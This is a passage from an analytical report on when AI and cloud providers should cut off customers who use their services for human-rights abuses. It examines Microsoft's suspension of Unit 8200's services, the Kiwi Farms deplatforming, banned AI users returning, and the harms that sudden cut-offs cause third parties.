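Other objections don't depend on one's view of the war. The court was advising on the duties of Israel, other states and the UN, so its opinion alone doesn't establish a duty for companies. OHCHR's test for banks, described earlier, requires a link between the harm and the product, and an Israeli clinic's use of a model to book appointments may have no such link. Albanese's recommendation covers only activities linked to abuse, but companies and their critics disagree about how far those links extend. A broad withdrawal could also deprive Palestinians of services they use.

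The best argument for her approach is that, as discussed earlier, persuasion is unlikely to work when a state directs the abuse. Yilmaz Vastardis and Van Ho, whose submission builds partly on her report, favour leaving for the same reason when a government commits systematic violations. On balance, the case for immediate withdrawal is strong for services that help run unlawful settlements or choose people to attack or detain, but much weaker for services with no real connection to the abuse. A company can't tell which kind it is providing without doing the due diligence.

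### What a provider with thousands of accounts can do

No provider can analyse a conflict separately for every API account. Miller and colleagues suggest mapping customers or users by name, but grouping them where there are large numbers of small ones. For example, an AI provider could assess the defence ministry individually and treat 300 online shops in the capital as one group.

The provider should first screen customers by where they operate. The Geneva Academy's Rule of Law in Armed Conflict website classifies current conflicts, and the World Bank and the OECD publish lists of fragile states. But a billing address may not show where a customer operates, since the contractor in the example might be registered in London. The provider should therefore ask business customers where they will use the service and whose lives it will affect.

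The second screen should be for the customer's sector. Military, police, telecoms, identity checks and logistics are the obvious ones to include. Health care and humanitarian aid should be included too, mainly so that the provider knows which customers it must not cut off by accident.

Suppose a provider has 40,000 accounts. Of these, 1,200 are connected to a high-risk place, and 90 of those are also in a listed sector. Reviewing each of the 90 for ten hours would take 900 hours, or about half a year's work for one employee. The other 1,110 could get a short questionnaire, and a closer look if their usage changes sharply. A company that earns billions of dollars can easily afford this.

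The International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation, advises companies in its *Guidance on Responsible Business in Challenging Contexts* (2024) to prepare a response plan for each high-risk location before a crisis, ideally from the day they enter the market. The plan should set out which events would trigger action and which red lines would make the company leave. The organisation also asks technology companies to consider whether their withdrawal would force clients to leave too. This is a good question for an AI provider, because an aid agency that has built its chatbot on one model may not be able to replace it in the middle of a war.

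An annual review isn't enough, since a customer can become dangerous without changing anything it does. A ministry that translated foreign news last month may start translating intercepted calls the day after a coup. The provider should look again at its high-risk customers in a country when:

- the government declares an emergency, blocks the internet or expels aid groups
- fighting starts, spreads or reaches a new region
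- a court or a UN investigation finds systematic abuses
- a customer's usage jumps, or it begins working in a new language
- a ceasefire begins, because violence often returns and old abusers may reappear as business partners

These screens won't catch everyone. A contractor can describe itself as a software company, and a customer that buys through a reseller may not appear in the provider's records. For high-risk countries, the provider should therefore require resellers to ask the same questions about place and sector and to pass on the answers.

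## What did Microsoft do about the Israeli military's use of its services?

On 25 September 2025, Microsoft switched off some of the cloud storage and AI services it sold to Israel's defence ministry, but kept the ministry as a customer. Seven weeks earlier, journalists had reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store millions of Palestinians' phone calls. The shutoff was the first known case of an American technology company halting services to the Israeli military since the Gaza war began, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*.

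### The first review found nothing

In February 2025, the Associated Press (AP) had reported on the military's use of Microsoft products. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) recounts that this use soared after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to compile phone calls and text messages gathered through mass surveillance. It transcribed and translated them, then checked them against its own AI systems for targeting airstrikes. Internal Microsoft data linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200.

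Microsoft responded on 15 May, in what Fortune described as apparently its first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war. Microsoft (2025) confirmed that it sold the ministry cloud and AI services, including translation, and had given the Israeli government limited emergency help to rescue hostages. The company said it had reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm. After interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents, it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its cloud or AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

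Microsoft admitted that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds. But neither limit explains what the review missed, because the recordings were reportedly on Microsoft's own servers.

A better explanation may be that the review relied on what employees chose to disclose. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) reports that some Microsoft engineers apparently knew the data included raw intelligence, and that staff in Israel appeared to understand its military purpose. None of this came out in the first review. Some of the staff in Israel had served in Unit 8200, so they had reasons to say little.

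### What the journalists reported

The Guardian published its investigation on 6 August 2025 with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on leaked Microsoft documents.

Before it used Azure, Unit 8200 could store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. With Azure, it could store the calls of millions, and sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". By July 2025, about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio, was stored on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. The documents don't show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

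The project began after the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Microsoft engineers helped build a separate, customised area of Azure for the unit, and one internal document described daily contact between the two sides. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and that the recordings were often a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Several sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

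Microsoft replied that its work with the unit was about cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians. One intelligence source found it hard to believe that Microsoft's Israeli managers hadn't known. The source said the managers weren't supposed to know exactly what the data was, but the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files.

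The Israeli army first said that its agreements with companies are legally supervised and that it follows international law. After publication, it denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial appears to conflict with what Microsoft found a few weeks later.

### How the second review worked

On 15 August, Microsoft announced a second review and promised to publish the factual findings. The law firm Covington & Burling ran it, with technical help from a consulting firm. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained the two principles behind the review in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees on 25 September: Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and it does not open customers' content in this type of investigation.

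The investigators therefore read Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but none of the ministry's files. They found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not see under its privacy commitments.

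A provider can evidently act without reading a customer's files if two different kinds of evidence agree. Intelligence sources described a huge archive of calls in the Netherlands, and Microsoft's own billing records showed the ministry renting storage there. Together, these made the allegation credible enough to justify switching off the services concerned. The billing records alone would have proved little, since thousands of terabytes could have been drone video or payroll backups, and the sources alone might have been lying or mistaken.

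Customer privacy explains why Microsoft couldn't know what was in the recordings or how officers used them, but it doesn't explain the rest of the company's ignorance. The leaked documents were Microsoft's own, and the volume of data, the daily contact with the unit and the expected revenue were all in its files before any journalist contacted it. AP had also already published the central allegation, so Microsoft could have made its August checks in February.

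The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) criticises the review for never examining the data, which leaves open exactly what the ministry stored and how it used it. But there is a good case for Microsoft's restraint. Hospitals and banks would be wary of a cloud company that opened a customer's files whenever a newspaper accused that customer of something. Microsoft's investigators would also have had to listen to private calls that the unit shouldn't have recorded. An independent inspector, working with the ministry's consent, could have answered the main questions with less intrusion. Microsoft hasn't said that it proposed one.

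### What stopped and what continued

Microsoft disabled "specified" subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not name the military unit affected, but news organisations and human rights groups identified it as Unit 8200. Microsoft has never published a list of the services it disabled.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the final report of June 2026, calls the measure a suspension. The company reviewed the decision with the ministry and gave it a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. This was fair, because the ministry knew far more about its own files than Microsoft did. But the final report doesn't state whether the ministry tried to do so, or what it would have to do to get the services back.

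In June 2026, Microsoft was still providing the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, including translation. It was also still helping to protect Israel from cyberattacks. The translation service is the most troubling of these, because AP had reported that the military was translating intercepted calls. Some part of the ministry can still use Microsoft's AI to translate, and the public cannot know what it translates.

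AP asked how Microsoft would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft wouldn't answer. A provider that doesn't look at content would struggle to notice another unit taking over the surveillance.

### Where did the data go?

According to Ynet, up to 8,000 terabytes of the surveillance data had been in a Dutch data centre, and the Guardian reported that it left the country soon after the August article. Sources thought the unit might be moving it to AWS, Amazon's cloud. Neither the army nor Amazon commented. In its final report, Microsoft says only that the ministry "apparently planned" to transfer the data to a competing cloud, and cites press reports.

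If the reports are right, Microsoft disabled the storage after the archive had been moved out, so the cut-off would have ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance without stopping the surveillance itself.

A more serious allegation is that Microsoft helped to move the data from Europe to Israel. Five campaign groups cited it in a May 2026 letter, published as Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*. A technician who resigned from a Microsoft data centre in Italy in June 2026 also alleged that the company had transferred the data, according to NDTV's *"Microsoft Powered Genocide"*. This could be consistent with a move to Amazon, which has promised Israel data centres inside the country. Customers normally expect help retrieving their data when they leave, but helping to move this archive after learning what it reportedly contained would have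 helped the surveillance to continue. Microsoft's final report doesn't address the allegation.

Israel's justice ministry had already warned in 2022 that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, according to +972 Magazine.

Israel Hayom, one of Israel's most widely read newspapers, concluded in *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) that the unit had lost large-scale data processing and AI analysis. Analysts expected some short-term loss of efficiency but didn't think the change would paralyse the unit's intelligence work. The newspaper also thought the episode strengthened Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's argument that Israel should become self-sufficient in security industries.

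### What the critics asked for

Human rights groups welcomed the decision but wanted Microsoft to go much further. The day after the announcement, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and four other groups wrote to the company. According to Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025), they urged it to review all its contracts with Israeli authorities, suspend any service contributing to abuses, and end the relationship where it found such services. Amnesty International (2025) separately called for an investigation of every contract, sale and transfer of surveillance and AI equipment to Israel.

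The groups also wanted the full findings, heightened due diligence, and reparations for Palestinians. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that signed the letter, objected that Covington, the law firm running the second review, had also run the first. If this is right, the firm was checking its own earlier work. Microsoft has named Covington only for the second review, and could settle the question by naming the firm that ran the first.

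The letter of May 2026 added a list of military units that reportedly use Azure, including an air force unit that manages databases of potential targets. It also mentioned Al-Munaseq, an Azure-based app that Palestinians use to request permits for work, family visits and medical care. The groups object to how much personal data the app collects, but switching it off overnight might leave a patient without a way to request a permit. A demand to withdraw from everything therefore needs to be worked out one service at a time.

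No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign by current and former Microsoft employees, was the harshest critic of Microsoft's response. Hossam Nasr, an organiser, called the September decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but complained to AP that the decision covered only a small subset of services to a single unit. The campaign dismissed the investigation as a sham when the final report came out (HG, 2026, *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft ‘sham’ investigation*).

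### The Israeli subsidiary and the final report

In May 2026, the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left the company. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) credits him with strong growth. But Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reported in *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* that a team from headquarters had come to Israel to look into the subsidiary's work with the ministry. The team had summoned Haimovich over a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. According to Globes, several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over management of the subsidiary. Globes also reported that headquarters had gone on to examine other military units, and a source told the newspaper that the affair had damaged the ministry's trust in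 Microsoft.

Microsoft announced the end of its inquiry on 4 June 2026, Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in the Guardian article *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*. Microsoft shared very little of the factual findings it had promised, writing that they "remain the same" as in September, when Smith had summarized them in two sentences. It didn't mention the departures in Israel or the examination of other units.

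Most of what was new concerned the future. Microsoft listed five areas of follow-up:

1. Better checks before it signs contracts for national security work.
2. A review of how it oversees employees with security clearances in certain countries outside the United States.
3. Periodic reviews of its usage rules and how it applies them, for example when a project grows or a political situation changes. It will also reconsider what triggers extra due diligence, including in conflict areas.
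4. Clearer guidance for employees on acceptable uses and on when to refer a question upwards.
5. More ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous channel called Trusted Technology Review.

The second area probably matters most. An engineer in Tel Aviv with a security clearance may be forbidden to tell a manager in the United States what a project is for. Microsoft says it will keep obeying clearance laws, so clearer guidance can't fully solve this problem. Microsoft could instead turn down any project whose purpose nobody at headquarters is allowed to know.

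None of the five areas includes a way of checking that a suspended use hasn't resumed under another subscription.

### Since June 2026

Shehadi (2026) reported in *Revealed*, a September article for the news site Middle East Eye, that Microsoft had signed a contract worth more than $100 million with the Israeli government in 2024. The Indian newspaper Madhyamam's account of that report, *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza genocide*, puts the value at about $125 million for software licences and says the contract runs until 2027. The Israeli budget documents behind the story don't identify the software or the units that use it. Licensing word-processing software is very different from storing an archive of phone calls, so the contract alone doesn't show that Microsoft is involved in abuse.

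In August, protest organisers were still demanding that Microsoft cut its ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

Investors are also pressing Microsoft to report on how well its human rights due diligence works. A proposal asking for this report won more than 26% of the vote in December 2025 but did not pass. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), shareholders with more than $300 million of stock have refiled it, while those who filed it the year before held $80 million. The vote is due on 8 December 2026, and the board recommends rejecting the proposal, according to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie*.

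### How the conduct compares with Principle 19

Principle 19 first requires a company to organise itself so that someone with authority acts on the harms it finds. Microsoft did this badly before August 2025. It had suitable rules, and its employees had been protesting about the ministry's contracts, but IHRB notes that the company acted in response to journalism rather than its staff's complaints. AP reports that more than a dozen employees lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests, which probably discouraged others from speaking up. Microsoft hasn't disclosed whether anyone assessed the human rights risks of the Unit 8200 project before it began.

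Microsoft has never said publicly whether it considers itself a contributor to the harm or only linked to it. If the journalists are right, it contributed, because its engineers adapted the service for an intelligence unit with a record of intrusive surveillance and worked with that unit every day, and its local managers had strong hints about the purpose. Microsoft says it sold a standard service and knew nothing. If so, it could at first claim to be only linked to the harm, but that claim became much weaker once AP published its findings in February 2025.

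Microsoft had more leverage than its rivals because it had not signed Project Nimbus, the Israeli government cloud contract that reportedly limits Google's and Amazon's power to withdraw services. It could therefore enforce its ordinary terms, and eventually did. Human Rights Watch points out that, until then, Microsoft had not publicly indicated any limits on its business with Israeli authorities. If it gave private warnings or set conditions before September 2025, they have not been disclosed. Microsoft may soon be able to use its leverage again. Globes reports that the ministry is due to renew a contract, on a smaller scale, at the end of 2026, and Microsoft could make the renewal depend on an independent check of how the military uses its AI services.

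Microsoft's cut-off came 50 days after the Guardian's article, which was quick for a legal investigation but slow for an allegation involving airstrikes. Microsoft could have confirmed the storage in the Netherlands from its own accounts within days, then suspended the AI services that could analyse the recordings while it kept investigating. Instead, the data was reportedly moved elsewhere during the investigation.

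The relationship was not crucial to Microsoft by any reasonable definition. In 2023, the company expected hundreds of millions of dollars from Unit 8200 over five years, according to the leaked documents. Even $900 million over that period would be $180 million a year, or about 0.05% of Microsoft's revenue in its 2026 financial year, which AktienCheck puts at $331.8 billion.

Under Principle 19, a company should also consider how ending a relationship would affect people. Microsoft disabled particular services, which avoided disrupting the ministry's cybersecurity and seems a better first step than closing every account. But it has published no assessment of who might be hurt. A proper assessment would have considered both the claim that the system prevented attacks on Israelis and the harm to Palestinians from recording nearly everyone's calls. The claim doesn't justify mass surveillance,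 since the unit could already store suspects' calls on its own servers, but Microsoft should have been able to show that it had considered the claim.

A company that keeps such a customer has to show that it is still reducing the harm. EFF credits Microsoft with doing more than Google or Amazon, and IHRB considers Microsoft far closer to the standard than Palantir, a data analysis company that openly supports Israel's military operations. Those assessments are fair, but Microsoft has not published anything about the other units that headquarters reportedly examined, or said whether it has carried out heightened due diligence on the services it still provides.

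If Microsoft contributed to the surveillance, it also owes a share of the remedy to the people whose calls the unit recorded. It has not publicly offered them anything, and it probably couldn't identify them because it never opened the files.

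## Does cutting off a customer stop the harm?

The evidence so far suggests that cutting off a determined customer usually delays the abuse rather than ending it. But ending the abuse is only one of four effects a cut-off might have. If a provider cut off a police force that used its speech model to find and detain peaceful protesters, for example, each effect would need different evidence.

| What the cut-off may do | What would show it |
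|---|---|
| Remove a capability | The police stop detaining people based on transcripts and don't start again with another model |
| Delay the abuse or raise its cost | The detentions resume, but weeks later, or with worse transcripts or more staff |
| Deter other customers | Other police forces drop similar plans, including forces that use other providers |
| End the provider's own part | None of the provider's models still does this work, under any account or through any reseller |

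The provider can investigate its own part using its records, but to learn about the other three effects it depends on people outside the company, such as lawyers for the detained protesters or journalists with sources in the police.

### What happened to Kiwi Farms

The best measurements come from a case that did not involve AI. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) studies Kiwi Farms, an online forum whose members harass people, often transgender or disabled people. Some victims have killed themselves. In August 2022, a member falsely told Canadian police that a trans activist had committed murders, and armed officers went to her home. She then campaigned for technology companies to stop serving the forum.

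Her main target was Cloudflare, which protected the forum from attacks that flood websites with traffic to knock them offline. Cloudflare at first refused, arguing that its departure would only slow the hateful content for a while. On 3 September, it changed its mind because of what it called an immediate threat to human life. Several other companies followed, including some of the largest internet carriers.

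Vu and colleagues had collected the forum's public posts since 2013, about 10.1 million by 59,200 users. They also collected messages from the forum's channels on the messaging app Telegram, web traffic estimates, and 4.6 million posts from a rival forum, Lolcow Farm.

Cloudflare's exit alone reduced activity by about 20%, since the forum was still available through a Russian competitor. That company dropped the forum two days later, and by 18 September it was completely offline and stayed that way for a week. The operators got it running again on 27 September, but it went down for another week in late October. They restored it on 30 October, eight weeks after Cloudflare left. It then remained fairly stable for the rest of the year, but with about half as many posts, active users and visits as before.

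The fall came mostly from people leaving, rather than from the remaining members posting less. About 87% of casual users left, as did about half of the core members, who had written around 80% of the posts. The publicity also attracted nearly 1,500 newcomers, whose posts were at first much more toxic than those of existing members. Many users moved to Telegram during the outages but returned once the forum was back. Activity on Lolcow Farm barely changed, so the fall at Kiwi Farms probably wasn't part of a general lull.

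The companies therefore removed the forum's capability for about two weeks in total and made it more expensive to run, because its owner had to build his own protection and hosting. Halving a harassment forum is an achievement, but Vu and colleagues had no data on harassment offline, so nobody knows whether fewer people were harassed. The most committed members, half of whom stayed, may well do most of the harm.

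They think this may be the best result anyone could expect from such a campaign. Campaigners lost interest within weeks, while the owner was skilled and strongly motivated to continue. In their view, a takedown is unlikely to work well unless someone can stop the site's operators, for example by arresting them.

The comparison with AI is loose. The forum's owner had copies of all its content and only needed somewhere to host it. An API customer has no copy of the model, so it loses the model completely, but it may be able to connect its software to a different one within a day. The forum also lost casual members during the outages, whereas police officers will stay in their jobs if their software is down for a week. Campaigners could identify each of the forum's new suppliers because the forum had to tell the public where to find it, but a ministry can change its AI provider in secret.

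A joint refusal by AI providers could have a larger effect than one by website hosts, because far fewer companies can supply a leading AI model than can host a website. An AI provider acting alone is in a position closer to Cloudflare's in the first two days.

### Banned users who come back

AI providers publish reports on people they ban for misuse. The reports mostly concern hackers, scammers and propagandists, who hide their identity, rather than enterprise clients with contracts. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which were only some of the accounts it banned in that period.

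Some of the people behind these accounts return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian propaganda operation, "Stop News", that the company had exposed a year earlier. It came back to ChatGPT and also appeared to use other companies' models to make videos. OpenAI also linked an operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. A Chinese network kept posting on X after it lost its ChatGPT accounts.

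Other groups prepare for bans. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who try to set up replacement accounts in bulk, so that losing one matters less. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one hacker attacked European political organisations for a month using only access stolen from legitimate customers. So closing an account doesn't always end even the provider's own part in the abuse. Anthropic follows some bans with extra monitoring for related activity, which seems essential.

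These reports make it hard to tell how often bans work. Anthropic (2025) called its safety measures "generally effective" but acknowledged that criminals keep looking for ways around them. Suppose a provider bans 832 users and later catches 100 of them with new accounts. The other 732 may have given up, moved to another company or returned unnoticed, and the provider's records would look the same in all three cases. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they may favor unusual ones because those make better reports.

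Some bans appear to have worked. Anthropic removed an account that a French advertising agency had used to produce articles for about 70 fake news sites, and believes it acted before the network could build a real audience. This may be right, but low readership isn't good evidence that a ban worked, because many such operations never find an audience anyway. When OpenAI caught Stop News for the second time, the operation's main X account had 172 followers.

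Cutting off a group does more to stop the harm when companies share what they know, because a group that several companies recognise has fewer other services to turn to. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the company began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, and later passed its own findings to other companies and the authorities.

### How much can open-weight models replace?

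Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so nobody can cut off a customer that already has a copy. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are now only months behind the best models that companies sell as a service.

How much a customer loses therefore depends on what it used the model for. Models from a year ago could already translate messages, transcribe speech and sort people into categories, which is most of what a security service needs for mass surveillance. Losing the newest model would hardly limit these uses. A customer that needs the newest model, perhaps to find unknown flaws in software, loses more, but an open-weight model may catch up within months, in which case the cut-off only delays the customer's access to that capability.

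Some abusers already use both kinds of model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concerns a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who described a campaign that used hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts to silence critics of the government. According to the user, teams in one province had tried the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines. OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

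Commercial models are still useful to abusers, even though free ones exist. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write propaganda even though OpenAI doesn't allow access from China and Chinese models were available. OpenAI doesn't know why. Convenience may be part of the reason, since running a large model takes expensive computers and people who can maintain them. According to Anthropic, another criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. He evidently thought it could do something the alternatives couldn't.

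Data centres and engineers who know the customer's system may also be harder to replace than the model, since an intelligence agency can download a translation model in an afternoon. Cutting off storage or custom support may therefore slow an abuse more than cutting off the model does, unless the customer has time to prepare. Unit 8200 reportedly moved its archive before Microsoft disabled the storage.

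### Do cut-offs deter anyone else?

Very little evidence exists on deterrence. The Kiwi Farms study found no significant change in how much people posted on the rival forum, but it didn't measure whether they harassed fewer people. Providers' reports can't settle the question either, because if a provider catches fewer police forces misusing its models next year, the forces may have stopped or become better at hiding it.

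Punished users do change their behaviour, but sometimes they adapt instead of stopping. French investigators cited by OpenAI found that Stop News used far fewer AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta exposed it. The operation continued with more text and video.

Ordinary businesses are probably easier to deter than propagandists or intelligence agencies. A tenant-screening firm that sees a competitor lose access to its model for rejecting applicants with foreign names can inexpensively avoid the same outcome by testing its own software. This works only if the firm hears about the cut-off and knows what the competitor did wrong. A government may instead demand a contract that prevents the provider from leaving, as Israel reportedly did with Project Nimbus.

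To measure deterrence properly, researchers would need to compare similar customers, including those of other providers, before and after a publicised cut-off. Providers could make this possible by giving independent researchers anonymised records of violations and bans.

### "If we leave, someone worse will supply them"

Providers can make a serious argument for staying with an abusive customer. Suppose a police force uses a model to choose which homes to search. The provider requires an officer to check every address and can see when usage jumps. If it leaves, a rival that doesn't require checks takes over within a week. The police search just as many homes, nobody checks the addresses, and the one company that might have objected can no longer see what is happening. A rival can certainly step in quickly. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon soon after Anthropic refused to drop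 its last two limits.

Some evidence supports the point about losing sight of the abuse. In October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI then found matching posts on several websites. If OpenAI had closed the account after the first request, it might never have learned that the campaign went ahead. Anthropic notes that it can often see an influence operation while people are still building it, but not once it is running.

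But a provider that watches an abuser is usually still serving them. Watching is defensible for a short time if the provider withholds help with the abuse and uses what it learns to warn victims or other companies. If it only collects evidence for months, the people being harmed gain nothing from its knowledge.

More importantly, a provider that contributes to the harm can't use this argument as an excuse. Under Principle 19, a company that contributes to harm should stop contributing, with no exception for companies whose competitors would step in. A driver who takes burglars to a house is still responsible, even though they could have called a taxi. If a provider's engineers are training a system to pick out dissidents for arrest, they have to stop, even if another company will take over the work.

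The arrests may continue or even increase after a provider cuts off the customer, so one objection is that doing so puts the provider's wish to avoid complicity above the victims' welfare. But the provider still has duties to the victims after it stops contributing, and it may be able to keep some influence by selling the customer harmless services. It can't keep helping with the arrests in exchange for a say in how many there are.

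Replaceability matters for a provider that is only linked to the harm, because it affects both the provider's leverage and the consequences of leaving, two of the factors the provider has to weigh. Suppose the police wrongly search 100 homes a month. If they need two weeks to install an equally good model, the provider spares about 50 homes in total by leaving. If it stays and the police accept conditions that prevent 30 wrongful searches a month, it has spared 60 homes after two months. But if a replacement would take six months, leaving spares 600 homes, while staying spares only 180 in that time.

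This calculation is easy to abuse because the provider knows what it will lose by leaving, while the 30 prevented searches are only a forecast. The provider should therefore have to name the likely replacement and estimate how soon it could take over, how well it would work and which safeguards would disappear. Claiming that someone else will do it isn't enough. Even if staying would lead to fewer wrongful searches, the provider would remain linked to 70 a month.

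A company can also argue that it should keep a customer because it is hard to replace. Harica, a Greek company that issues security certificates, announced in May 2023 that it would revoke those of Kiwi Farms' dark-web site because of concerns about harassment connected to suicides. According to Vu and colleagues, it postponed the decision a day later, after someone pointed out that only one other company issued such certificates. Harica also wanted to wait for further police investigation, which is a better reason. If companies can cite both being easy to replace and being hard to replace as reasons to stay, they can always justify keeping a customer.

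A provider linked to the harm that stays because a worse supplier would replace it still needs a deadline and a test of whether staying helps. If, after two months, the police are still wrongly searching 100 homes a month, staying isn't protecting anyone.

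## Whom can a sudden cut-off hurt?

A cut-off can harm people who had no part in the abuse. Suppose a software company uses one account with an AI provider both to help the police track protesters and to run the booking system for 200 clinics. If the provider closes the account, patients can't make appointments, nurses can't open old messages, and hourly receptionists lose shifts. Under Principle 19, the provider should consider such harm before closing the account.

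The people a sudden cut-off can hurt are easy to overlook because most have no contract with the provider. A software company can have its lawyers contest the cut-off, but a patient may not know that their clinic uses AI.

### Losing a service overnight

Customers can lose an AI model quickly, as happened in June 2026 because of a US government order unrelated to Principle 19. The order, which Anthropic received on 12 June, banned all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026). Customers regained access on 1 July, after 19 days.

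The letter didn't explain the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that this workaround could help hackers. The company considered the problem too narrow to justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

That is an enormous number of people, but few of them could have come to depend on Fable 5, which was only three days old. Someone who had used an older model on Monday could presumably go back to it. The episode is therefore little evidence of what happens when a provider withdraws a model that a hospital has relied on for a year. A cut-off under Principle 19 can also be more complete, because a customer whose account is closed loses the older models too.

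Mythos 5 was harder to replace. Anthropic had released it only to selected companies because it was unusually good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. A company halfway through checking its own code would have lost the tool, and 19 days is a long time to leave a serious flaw open. The European Union had gained access to Mythos earlier that month, after weeks of talks. Its spokesman responded to the withdrawal by citing Europe's need for "technological sovereignty".

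How badly losing a model hurts people depends mainly on what they used it for and what they can use instead. A shop can write its own advertisements for a few weeks, but a clinic that laid off its interpreters when it bought a translation model may be unable to treat some patients safely.

A hurried replacement can also be dangerous. A customer that switches models within a day won't have had time to test the new one. Suppose the clinics' translation service handles 2,000 consultations a day and makes one serious mistake in every 1,000. If an untested replacement makes five in every 1,000, serious mistakes will rise from two a day to ten, even though the service appears to be working again. The patients don't speak the doctor's language, so they are unlikely to notice the mistakes or complain about them.

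### Records out of reach

A customer can replace a model more easily than it can replace its own files. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court. In a statement quoted in The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), it accused Microsoft of restricting access to "its own data, proprietary tools, and products" even though Nayara had paid for its licences in full.

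Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian company. Employees could then write to one another, but Rediff couldn't recover the emails and files stored with Microsoft, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayaras digital tool access after EU sanctions*.

Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, 12 days after the EU announced the sanctions and two days after Nayara publicised its complaint. Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025) reports that Microsoft was also talking to the EU about "service continuity". Nayara then withdrew its petition (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). Nayara described the outcome as a ruling in its favour.

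The lasting damage appears to have been small. In the statement reported in WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025), Nayara said there had been "no disruption to business continuity" and that its data was intact. The refinery cut its output around this time, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts because of the sanctions.

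Nayara, which runs India's second-largest single-site refinery, could go to court within days. A small charity that lost access to its files in the same way might not be able to afford a lawyer. The loss may also hurt other people more than the charity. If the charity helps refugees, for example, a family could miss an asylum deadline because nobody can open their documents. The family can't sue the provider for access, and getting the files back a month later wouldn't reverse a deportation.

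An AI customer may also lose its conversation history with a model, or a custom version that it spent months training. If the customer was abusing people, this data may be the victims' best evidence, so a provider that deletes everything when it closes the account could protect the abuser.

### Cutting off more than the law requires

Nayara argued that the suspension rested on Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). Refusing business that sanctions allow is called over-compliance. It isn't clear whether Microsoft over-complied, though the quick restoration suggests it could have avoided suspending everything at once.

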